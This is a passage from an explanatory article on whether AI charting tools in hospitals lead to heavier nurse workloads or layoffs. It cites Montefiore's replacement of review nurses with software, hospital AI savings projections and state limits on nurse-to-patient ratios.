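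More capacity means treating more patients, which may be a good use of the saved time if people are waiting for care. But time a nurse spends on an extra patient can't also be used for a longer lunch break. Jefferson has not said how it would divide the hours between these aims, and it has not announced any plan to give nurses more patients.

### Staffing after the tools arrive

No published studies seem to compare how many patients each nurse has before and after a hospital introduces voice charting or drafted summaries. The clearest case of job losses involves nurses who do different work, reviewing charts and arguing with insurers for coverage. In July 2026 Montefiore, one of the New York hospitals with the new AI safeguards, planned to replace 12 of these nurses with software, according to NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026). The union says the plan violates the contract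 its members had won a few months earlier. LaborPress' *Twelve Laid Off NYSNA-Represented Nurses At Montefiore Hospital In The Bronx* later described the nurses as laid off, so the safeguards apparently did not prevent the layoffs.

Penn Medicine also projects $105 million in financial benefits from AI by the 2028 fiscal year, and Mount Sinai in New York expects $50 million this year, according to *The health systems turning AI into measurable ROI* in Becker's Hospital Review. These totals cover many uses of AI, including billing and office work, and do not show that either hospital plans to employ fewer ward nurses.

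The risk that nurses using Oracle's tool will be assigned more patients depends partly on where they work. California law limits a nurse on an ordinary medical or surgical ward to five patients, so Kern Medical could not use the saved time to assign a sixth. Florida has no comparable limit for hospital wards. During its evaluation, BayCare could record the number of patients per nurse on each unit, along with overtime and time at the bedside, so its nurses could see how the saved time was used.
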